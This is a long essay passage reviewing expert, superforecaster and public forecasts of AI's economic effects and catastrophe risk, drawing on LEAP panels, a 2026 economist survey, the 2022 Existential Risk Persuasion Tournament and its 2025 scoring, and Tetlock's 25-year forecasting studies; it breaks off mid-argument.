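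The institute's highlights give each of these health gaps at only one date, which doesn't show when the gap opens up. Both worlds start from the same present, so if the life expectancy gap grew steadily, it would be about three years by 2050.

The gap in deaths can't keep growing forever if both worlds make progress, because deaths can't fall below zero. If deaths continue to fall at the yearly rates the forecasts imply, about 1.5% in the slow world and 5.8% in the rapid one, the gap would peak in the mid-2050s. By 2100 it would be about 740,000 deaths, down from 1.15 million in 2050. Over the same period, the ratio of deaths in the slow world to deaths in the rapid one would rise from 3.3 to about 30.

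In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, against about 2% over the past two decades. For emerging and developing economies, the forecast is close to 6%, compared with 4.4% in 2025 and nearly 6% in the 2000s. Some panelists thought AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, so poorer ones could no longer use it to move workers into more productive jobs. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be at least 10% in advanced economies and at least 11% in the others.

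Panelists forecast the world's average life satisfaction on the Cantril ladder, on which people rate their lives from 0 to 10. The average was 5.44 in 2025. Most median forecasts rise only to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, and none exceeds 6.1 in any scenario. Panelists pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had barely moved the score. Those who expected it to stay flat or fall also thought the new wealth would not be widely shared and that AI could leave people without a sense of purpose.

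Panelists still expect people to value AI. They estimated how much the average American chatbot user would need to be paid to give up AI for a month. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said about $450 for 2026 and, if progress is rapid, $1,500 for 2030. Heavy users pull this average up, so it could more than triple without much change for a typical user.

### The survey of economists

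*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) contains a larger set of economic forecasts, with figures for both 2030 and 2050. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Respondents, who took eight hours on average, forecast the US economy with no scenario specified and then under the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. For some outcomes they also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, the values they thought the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below and a 10% chance of exceeding.

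Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and continent. Only two of the 69 were among the Nobel laureates and other prominent economists whom the researchers had tried to recruit.

On average, the economists gave the slow-progress scenario a 39% chance of best matching AI in 2030, the moderate scenario 47% and the rapid scenario 14%. The table shows median forecasts of annual growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049.

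| Group | No scenario | Slow | Rapid | Rapid minus slow, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5%, 2.5% | 2.0%, 2.0% | 3.3%, 3.5% | 1.3, 1.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5%, 3.0% | 2.3%, 2.6% | 3.7%, 5.3% | 1.4, 2.7 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5%, 2.5% | 2.2%, 2.2% | 3.7%, 4.0% | 1.5, 1.8 |

The three groups largely agree on how much rapid progress would add in the late 2020s. For the late 2040s, AI experts expect it to add almost twice as much as in the late 2020s, while economists expect it to add nearly the same amount. The gap between these two groups' forecasts under rapid progress grows from 0.4 percentage points to 1.8 over that period.

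None of these groups expects explosive growth. In the rapid scenario, the median AI expert's 90th-percentile growth forecast for the late 2040s is 9.3%, and the median economist's is 7%. The stronger-AI branch of Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's illustrative probability tree includes a 45% chance of growth above 15%. Few of these respondents would be likely to accept that probability, even for the US alone.

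### Why rapid progress barely moves the overall forecast

It may seem odd that economists give moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance and still expect ordinary growth. The law of total probability explains most of it. For 2025–2029 the economists' medians are 2.0% if progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or about 2.5%, which matches their forecast without a scenario. (Medians don't have to add up this neatly, but here they do.)

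The rapid scenario has little effect on the overall forecast because economists think it is unlikely and expect growth under it to be only about one percentage point higher than the average of the other two scenarios. Doubling its probability to 28% would raise the overall forecast by less than 0.15 percentage points. As a rough check, the median economist on the LEAP panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in this survey, and still forecast growth of 2.5% for 2030.

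The economists' flat 2.5% growth forecast does include some effect from AI. Karger and colleagues compare it with nine government and private forecasts. Eight of these put growth in the late 2020s between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the two that extend to the late 2040s put it at 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists' forecast is therefore about half a percentage point higher than most of the others at first and about one point higher twenty years later, though AI need not account for all of the difference.

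Small differences in growth also add up. If growth moves evenly between the two periods, the US economy would be 25% larger in 2050 under the economists' rapid-scenario forecast than under their forecast without a scenario. Compared with the slow scenario, it would be about 7% larger by 2030 and 40% larger by 2050, even though the gap in growth rates hardly changes.

### Slow diffusion and effects after 2030

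Economists most often explained their modest growth forecasts by the time a technology takes to spread through the economy. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise measured productivity. Their forecasts of AI use reflect this lag. In 2024, people used generative AI for about 3% of working hours. If progress is rapid enough that AI could outperform people at most tasks in 2030, the median economist expects that share to be 24% in 2030 and 62% in 2050.

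If that is right, the economic effects of AI built by 2030 will mostly come later, and data from 2030 will be of little use for predicting their size. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the economy from 2026 to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In the most modest of their three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. Someone who measured an effect of that size in 2030 could not tell whether it would stay small or grow.

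Slow diffusion should also make growth much faster in the late 2040s than in the late 2020s. The AI experts do forecast this, with growth rising from 3.7% to 5.3% if progress is rapid, but the economists forecast a rise only from 3.3% to 3.5%. Economists also mentioned obstacles that may not go away with time, including an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought that rapid progress could itself hold growth back by driving people out of work or causing unrest. Respondents may also have anchored on the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently.

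The survey's dates may also hide part of the effect. A technology that makes an economy more productive raises its growth rate only while its use is spreading. Suppose AI eventually raises output by 30%. If it spreads evenly over twenty years from 2030, it adds about 1.3 percentage points to growth each year until 2050. If it spreads over ten years, it adds about 2.6 points a year until 2040. In the ten-year case, growth would look normal in both of the survey's periods because the whole increase would fall between them.

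A ten-year spread is plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. The author gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. He puts the equivalent gap for personal computers at about twenty years, and notes that AI has so far spread faster than they did in nearly every way. His view and the economists' could be consistent with similar growth rates in the late 2040s while implying very different 2030s.

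### What the economists disagree about

Two economists might forecast different growth rates because they expect different progress in AI, or because they expect different results from the same progress. Cunningham (2025) argued that most disagreement about AI's economic effects comes from different expectations about progress. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread around their average.

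They first fitted a probability distribution to each economist's percentiles. They then combined these into one distribution, as if drawing a scenario at random, then an economist, then an outcome from that economist's forecast for that scenario. If Y is the outcome, R the scenario and I the economist, the total variance splits into three terms:

$$V[Y] = E\big[V(Y \mid R, I)\big] + E\big[V(E[Y \mid R, I] \mid R)\big] + V\big(E[Y \mid R]\big)$$

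The first term is each economist's own uncertainty about outcomes at a given pace of AI progress. The second is disagreement between economists about those outcomes. The third comes from differences between the scenarios, and the researchers split it into uncertainty about which scenario will occur and disagreement about how likely each one is.

| Share of variance among economists | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Labour force participation, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
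|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty, given the pace | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement, given the pace | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the pace | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Standard deviation, in points | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 6.7 |

Disagreement about the pace of AI accounts for almost none of the variance. Leaving uncertainty aside, about 98% of the economists' disagreement over growth is about what follows from a given pace. For labour force participation (the share of adults who work or are looking for work), this kind of disagreement also grows quickly with the horizon, from a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points for 2030 to 4.2 for 2050.

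The method can produce the opposite result. In the researchers' invented example, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other gives it 10%, but both expect it to transform growth, and differences between the scenarios account for 89% of the variance. The real economists' forecasts give a different result because the range of growth they consider possible in one scenario overlaps heavily with the range in the others.

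The calculation merges slow and moderate progress into a single scenario, because respondents gave percentiles only for rapid progress and for forecasts that assumed no scenario. Two economists who disagree about whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore appear to disagree about its consequences. This weakness probably doesn't change the result. A quarter of the economists give slow progress a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter give it 60% or more. Raising the chance from 17% to 60% would change expected growth by only about 0.25 percentage points, whereas the middle half of their growth forecasts for the moderate scenario alone spans 0.8 points.

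Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have pictured the same scenario differently. Each scenario combines intellectual and physical abilities, and someone who imagined rapid progress in software but slow progress in robotics would expect different economic results. Respondents' written explanations suggest that this was the most common departure from the scenario text, and the researchers think it had a limited effect.

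Based on the same numbers, learning in 2030 whether progress had been rapid would, on average, remove only about 5% of the variance in economists' forecasts of growth in 2050 and 4% for labour force participation. These are the shares that come from differences between scenarios. If progress had been rapid, economists would become less certain about growth in 2050, because the standard deviation of their combined forecasts is 2.7 points in that scenario, compared with 2.2 overall.

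### Which gaps widen with time

The economists' medians for other US outcomes show how much the effect of a longer horizon depends on what people are forecasting.

| Outcome | Slow and rapid, 2030 | Slow and rapid, 2050 | Gap, 2030 to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours that use generative AI | 8.0%, 24.2% | 25.0%, 62.0% | 16.2 to 37.0 points |
| Labour force participation | 61.5%, 59.3% | 59.2%, 55.0% | 2.2 to 4.2 points |
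| Workers' share of economic output | 55.0%, 52.0% | 52.0%, 45.0% | 3.0 to 7.0 points |
| Median household income | $83,046, $87,000 | $91,864, $100,000 | $3,954 to $8,136 |
| Unemployment | 5.0%, 6.0% | 5.0%, 6.0% | 1.0 to 1.0 points |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 6.7, 6.5 | 6.7, 6.5 | 0.2 to 0.2 |

The first four gaps roughly double. For the use of AI at work, the change again depends on the scale. The gap in percentage points more than doubles, but the ratio falls from 3.0 to 2.5 because use grows proportionally faster in the slow world.

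Economists linked the fall in participation to AI replacing workers, though they also expected some people to retrain and move to other jobs. Karger and colleagues use the 4.2-point gap in 2050 to estimate that AI would remove about 10 million people from the labour force. They caution that this is not a clean causal estimate.

Unemployment stays level while participation falls, which is possible because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Someone who looked only at unemployment might conclude that AI's effect on jobs had stopped growing after 2030.

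Respondents expect people's ratings of their life satisfaction to change little whatever happens to the economy. In the US, rapid progress slightly lowers the median economist's forecast of life satisfaction, although it raises household income. Superforecasters expect a score of 7.0 in 2050 in every scenario.

Economists and superforecasters both expect wealth inequality to rise, but they disagree about whether rapid progress would affect it more by 2050 than by 2030. The richest tenth of American households held 71% of the country's wealth in 2023. The assumption of rapid progress adds 1.8 percentage points to the median economist's forecast of that share for 2030 and 5 points for 2050. It adds 2.3 points to the median superforecaster's forecast for 2030 but only half a point for 2050. Economists often explained their forecasts by a shift of income from labour to capital, which could keep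 concentrating wealth for decades. They also cited taxes and redistribution, which governments could use to limit that concentration.

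## The 2022 existential risk tournament and its scoring in 2025

Most of LEAP's forecasts are too recent to score. The same institute ran an older project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which asked 169 people 172 questions between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, researchers knew the answers to 38 of the questions. The institute wanted to test whether people with opposed views could persuade each other, and whether people who were more accurate on near-term questions tended to hold any particular view of long-term risk.

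About half of the participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the tournament, describes its four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the merged groups debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. In the last stage, participants saw other groups' forecasts and arguments and could revise their own forecasts once more.

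Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. They think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support of this, they found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern could also arise without bias, because someone who expects the danger to arrive in the 2040s has no reason to give unusual forecasts for 2024.

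### Reciprocal scoring

An accuracy prize for 2100 would come decades too late to motivate anyone, so the XPT used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. They scored higher the closer these predictions were to what those groups actually forecast.

The method comes from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). In the original version, forecasters with strong records form two independent teams, and each person's pay depends on how close their forecast is to the other team's median. A forecaster who thinks the other team is skilled and works hard can best predict its median by estimating the truth.

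But people can also agree without doing any work. In the paper's example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues rule out the low-effort outcomes by assuming that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone who works hard expects to reach the same answer.

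They also give a more general model, in which a forecaster chooses a forecast f to maximise

$$U = -\alpha(f-\theta)^2 - \pi(f-\bar f)^2 - C(e)$$

Here θ is the truth, f̄ is the average of everyone else's forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize and C(e) is the cost of effort. The best forecast is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects others to say:

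$$f = \frac{\alpha\,E[\theta] + \pi\,E[\bar f\,]}{\alpha+\pi}$$

If she expects the others to be right on average, the two expectations are the same and she reports her honest view. If she thinks they are all too optimistic, she still moves her answer towards theirs, going 80% of the way when π is four times as large as α. A bigger prize encourages more effort, but it also moves people's answers closer to the consensus.

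The XPT partly avoided this by asking for the two answers separately. A participant could therefore report an unpopular view and still score well by predicting that others would reject it. But the score rewards knowing what other forecasters think, and does not directly reward being right about 2100.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could soon be checked. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups, which forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than a month ahead. People who competed to match a panel of superforecasters (the reciprocal group) were about as accurate as people who competed to match the actual outcomes, and both did better than people with no accuracy incentive. On a broader measure that used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group scored on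 outcomes. This is decent evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. But the superforecasters were themselves accurate on these questions, and nobody knows whether they are accurate about 2100.

A second study in the same paper shows that forecasters can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams did not communicate, yet they ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for total deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, but the actual total had reached nearly 317,000 by late September of that year. Afterwards, 7 of the 19 people who completed an anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

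Forecasters might also understate the risk of extinction because nobody could collect winnings afterward. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the XPT tried to limit this by offering most of its money for other things, including persuasive arguments, forecasts of smaller disasters on the way to extinction, and predictions of other people's answers.

### What participants forecast for AI in 2022

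Participants made their last updates on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their forecasts are best read as opinion from that time. The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, taken from a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. Catastrophe has the same definition as in LEAP, and extinction means that AI reduces the world's population below 5,000.

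| AI risk | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts divided by superforecasters | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Experts minus superforecasters, in points | 0.34 | 4.3 | 9.9 |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Experts divided by superforecasters | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |
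| Experts minus superforecasters, in points | 0.02 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

The ratio between the two groups' forecasts falls even though the gap in percentage points grows. The falling ratio suggests that they disagree partly about timing. Superforecasters expected advanced AI later, with a median date of 2060 against 2046 for the experts, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Both groups were very unsure, with 90% intervals of 2035 to 2120 for superforecasters and 2029 to 2097 for experts.

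The 14-year difference in timing is far too small to explain the table, though. If the risk forecast by the experts accumulates evenly between their forecast dates, it reaches the superforecasters' 2050 figure in the early 2030s, a little under 20 years earlier, and their 2100 figure in the late 2030s, more than 60 years earlier. The groups must also disagree about how dangerous advanced AI would be once it existed.

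The participants' written arguments support the same conclusion. Some were about timing, such as whether AI would keep improving as developers made it larger, but others would apply at any date. Sceptics thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that an AI would gain little by hunting down people in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. More worried participants replied that AI might find new methods as it improved itself and might need to succeed only once.

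The ratio of 35 for 2030 is also sensitive to small changes in the superforecasters' median. If that median had been 0.05% instead of 0.01%, the ratio would have been 7, about the same as for 2050. Few people have a feel for the difference between one chance in 10,000 and one in 2,000. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events.

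The gap in percentage points is more robust, and nearly all of it is about what happens after 2030. Reaching 2030 without an AI catastrophe would therefore give almost no evidence about which group is right. Someone who started out thinking the two groups equally likely to be right should lower their confidence in the experts only from 50% to 49.9%.

A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AI that can fully and cheaply replace human labour arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, up from 0.225% for the same people in the tournament. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Hadshar takes this to mean that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate of AI extinction risk if such AI arrives. However, the tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, while the survey question, as she quotes it, asked for the probability of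 human extinction without naming a cause. Karger says in the interview that the forecasts of extinction from any cause were already 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts as a whole, so some or all of the increase could come from the wording.

The survey is more useful for comparing dates, because it used the same wording for each date. On the same assumption, superforecasters gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2200 and AI experts gave 7%. The ratio between their forecasts falls from 6 for 2100 to 2.3 for 2200, and the gap falls from five percentage points to four, so here the groups converge on both measures, though only slightly in points. When the survey instead assumed that AI had made the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year, the gap was two points for both dates.

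The two groups had fairly similar priorities, although their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed sixfold. Both gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Superforecasters did this even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100.

### The forecasters with the highest reciprocal scores

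Participants who predicted other people's answers well tended to be less worried about AI. Among the top fifth on this reciprocal score, the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 1.82% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. If the score identifies the best judges of the long run, then counting only their forecasts removes most of the disagreement between the two groups and favors the lower estimates.

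There are good reasons not to rely on this. The top fifth contains only five AI experts. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, while the two groups predicted experts' answers about equally well. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

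The scoring may also have favoured low estimates because people often assume that others think as they do. Most participants gave low probabilities, so anyone who projected their own estimate onto everyone else would have scored well if it was low, even without any special insight, and badly if it was high. Karger and colleagues did find that the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts, which is a different mistake from misjudging AI.

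### How the first 38 questions turned out

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored the forecasts against outcomes for the first time. The 38 questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

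Individual participants, however, did not beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or things that change slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

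This result is humbling, though the rules would help little with the questions that prompted the tournament. Each year, a no-change rule would predict no AI catastrophe, and it would be right until one happened.

AI was one of the subjects that changed quickly. The table gives the probabilities participants had assigned to AI's actual results on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

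| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level Olympiad performance by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Because the experts expected faster progress in both fields, they were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate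 technology, which helps to explain why the two groups' overall scores across 38 questions were so close.

The experts gave each of the four AI outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Largely the same advances in language models lie behind all four, so it may be more sensible to treat them as a single test that favours the experts by about 3 to 1 than as independent tests, which together would favour them by about 65 to 1. Someone who began by trusting both groups equally would then give the experts 75% of the weight. That person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, a weighted average of the two groups' forecasts, would rise from 7.1% to 9.5%.

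Even that modest increase depends on the large assumption that whatever made the experts better at forecasting test scores also makes them better at forecasting catastrophes. Knowing that language models will improve quickly helps more in predicting when powerful AI will arrive than in predicting whether governments will control it or whether its aims will match ours.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk

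The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about the long run. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' median risk estimates for 2100. It also calculated correlations between accuracy and estimates of several long-term risks. It describes these correlations as "all close to zero", and none was statistically significant.

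Neither the worried nor the sceptical participants did measurably better on the short-run questions. If one side had been right about the long run because its members were better forecasters in general, we might have expected them to do better on these questions too. So neither side can use these results to claim that the better forecasters agree with it. This matters most for the superforecasters, because their record is the main reason for deferring to them, and they were not measurably more accurate than the experts even at short range.

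Forecasting skill may still be relevant to 2100 despite a correlation near zero, partly because the sample is small. If the calculation included all 169 participants and gave a correlation of exactly zero, the 95% interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.15. For 30 AI experts alone, it would run from about −0.36 to 0.36. The tournament is therefore good evidence against a strong relationship across all participants, but it could easily have missed a moderate one among people who know AI well.

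The accuracy scores are also an imperfect measure of skill, because luck has a large effect on scores from 38 questions, some of which have correlated outcomes. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.15. The institute had also chosen nearly all the participants for their expertise or record, so their skill may have varied too little for a relationship with risk estimates to show clearly.

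Few of the questions were about AI, and accuracy on the others may be unrelated to accuracy about AI risk. A participant could have lowered their score by misjudging the price of hydrogen and still have understood AI better than anyone else. A separate correlation for the AI questions would be more relevant, but there were so few that one surprise, such as the speed of progress in language models, could determine the result.

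The questions about rare disasters are the most similar to the questions about extinction, but they do the least to separate good forecasters from bad ones. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose one person gives a nuclear attack a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%. If no attack happens, the first gets a penalty of 0.0001 and the second a penalty of almost zero. Two people could disagree a hundredfold about every rare disaster and still get practically the same score if none of them happened. Someone who gives a 20% chance to a test result that then occurs gets a penalty of 0.64, which is 6,400 times the penalty for the 1% forecast.

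Skill at short-range forecasting may not indicate skill at long-range forecasting. The scored questions extended at most about three years ahead, while 2100 was 78 years away. Three-year forecasts depend heavily on knowing recent data and not overreacting to news, which may help little over several decades. Scoring forecasts made decades ago, some with horizons of 25 years, is a better test of long-range skill.

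The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute will be able to compare long-run beliefs with accuracy over five to eight years. In a study after the tournament, the institute brought together people with opposed views on AI and searched for near-term questions that would do more to change minds. One XPT question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, someone who trusted both groups equally should put 90% of their trust in the experts on forecasting AI's arrival. If he does not, the experts' share should fall only from 50% to 48%, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

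## How well people and AI systems forecast decades ahead

In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Few people expected the 25-year forecasts to show any skill. The last of them could be checked in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024). Astral Codex Ten calls their study the one bright spot in research on long-range forecasting.

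### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Fifteen of the 47 counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group counted as experts on borders and secession. Each year's questionnaire listed 21 countries that might become declared nuclear powers, which required a test explosion, and the 1997 questionnaire added 40 possible border changes. Participants spent about a minute on each country. They could only answer in steps of ten percentage points and had to round anything below 5% to zero, so 65% of all answers were zero.

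India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers within 25 years. Two of them were on both lists, so five of the 42 nuclear questions ended in a change, as did nine of the 40 border questions.

The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "no change" rule always gives change a probability of zero. The "base rate" rule gives every country a probability equal to the share of countries that changed, which nobody could have known in advance.

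| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status, non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status, no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Nuclear status, base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
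| Borders, base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Forecasts on both subjects were less accurate at longer horizons. At five years the proliferation experts only matched the two rules, but at 25 years their error was at most half that of the base rate rule. On average they gave a 72% chance to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. When experts gave a chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

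Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders at any horizon, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the science behind nuclear status is better. Nuclear engineering is well understood, and a forecaster may need to know only a few things about a country, such as whether it has a weapons programme and whether it feels its survival is at stake. Political science has no equally reliable account of when borders change.

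### Forecasts of nuclear war to 2097

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years.

| Average forecast | By 2007 | By 2022 | By 2047 | By 2097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation experts | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Non-experts | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Non-experts divided by experts | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Non-experts minus experts, in points | 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

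These two groups converge on both measures. The experts scored better for the first 25 years because there was no nuclear war, but this doesn't help with 2097, for which both groups gave nearly the same number. In the XPT, by contrast, participants disagreed widely about 2100, but their short-run accuracy was uncorrelated with their long-run views.

Forecasters who saw nuclear deterrence as fragile gave higher chances of war, and the correlation was stronger for longer horizons. It was 0.55 for ten years and 0.77 for a hundred, so the share of variation associated with this belief roughly doubled, from 30% to 59%. Part of the increase may come from the coarse scale, which made small short-run probabilities hard to tell apart. Still, the pattern suggests that a forecast for a century ahead depends heavily on the forecaster's general theory of how the world works, which can't be tested quickly.

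The experts' good record on nuclear war is also based on a single run of history. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. We also can't infer much about the size of the risk from the absence of war. If the true risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance of going 25 years without a nuclear war.

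### Why AI is harder to forecast than borders

Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They wanted outcomes that change in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. Someone who knew the world of 1997 well already knew most of what mattered about Sweden's nuclear status in 2022, but very little about the AI of 2022.

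Long-range questions about technology can also miss what turns out to matter. Harford retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast could have been perfectly accurate and still useless, because the company hadn't asked whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles.

Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to decay faster where the rate of change is unstable. They suggest that the best forecasters in their study may be the most exposed to this, because those forecasters came closest to assuming a steady risk and compounding it over time. The LEAP experts' median forecasts of an AI catastrophe also roughly fit a constant yearly risk. Extending their 0.3% chance by 2030 at the same yearly rate gives 1.6% by 2050 and 4.9% by 2100, close to the panel's medians of 2% and 5%.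 The match may be a coincidence, but a constant yearly risk is a more natural assumption for an old border dispute than for a technology whose abilities may be unrecognisable by 2050.

The study also fitted curves to the scores and extended them. On these curves, border forecasts made just over 50 years ahead are no better than answering 50% to every question, while the proliferation experts still do better than that at 100 years. The curves rest on only three horizons, so they are little more than a guess. AI catastrophe seems likely to be more like secession than bomb-building, given how little settled theory there is. If so, forecasts for 2100 are already too far ahead to expect much skill.

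In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser concluded that we can learn little of value from past long-range forecasting exercises. Many of the forecasts were too vague to check, and few came with a probability or with a simple rule to compare them against. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is precise enough to check, but we can't tell whether it took any skill without knowing what simply extending the trend would have given.

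### The objection that the probabilities have no method

No one has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophe, not even a poor one like the record for 25-year forecasts. A 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, which they reissued in October 2026, argues that there are only three ways to persuade a sceptic to accept a probability, and that two of them fail for extinction caused by AI.

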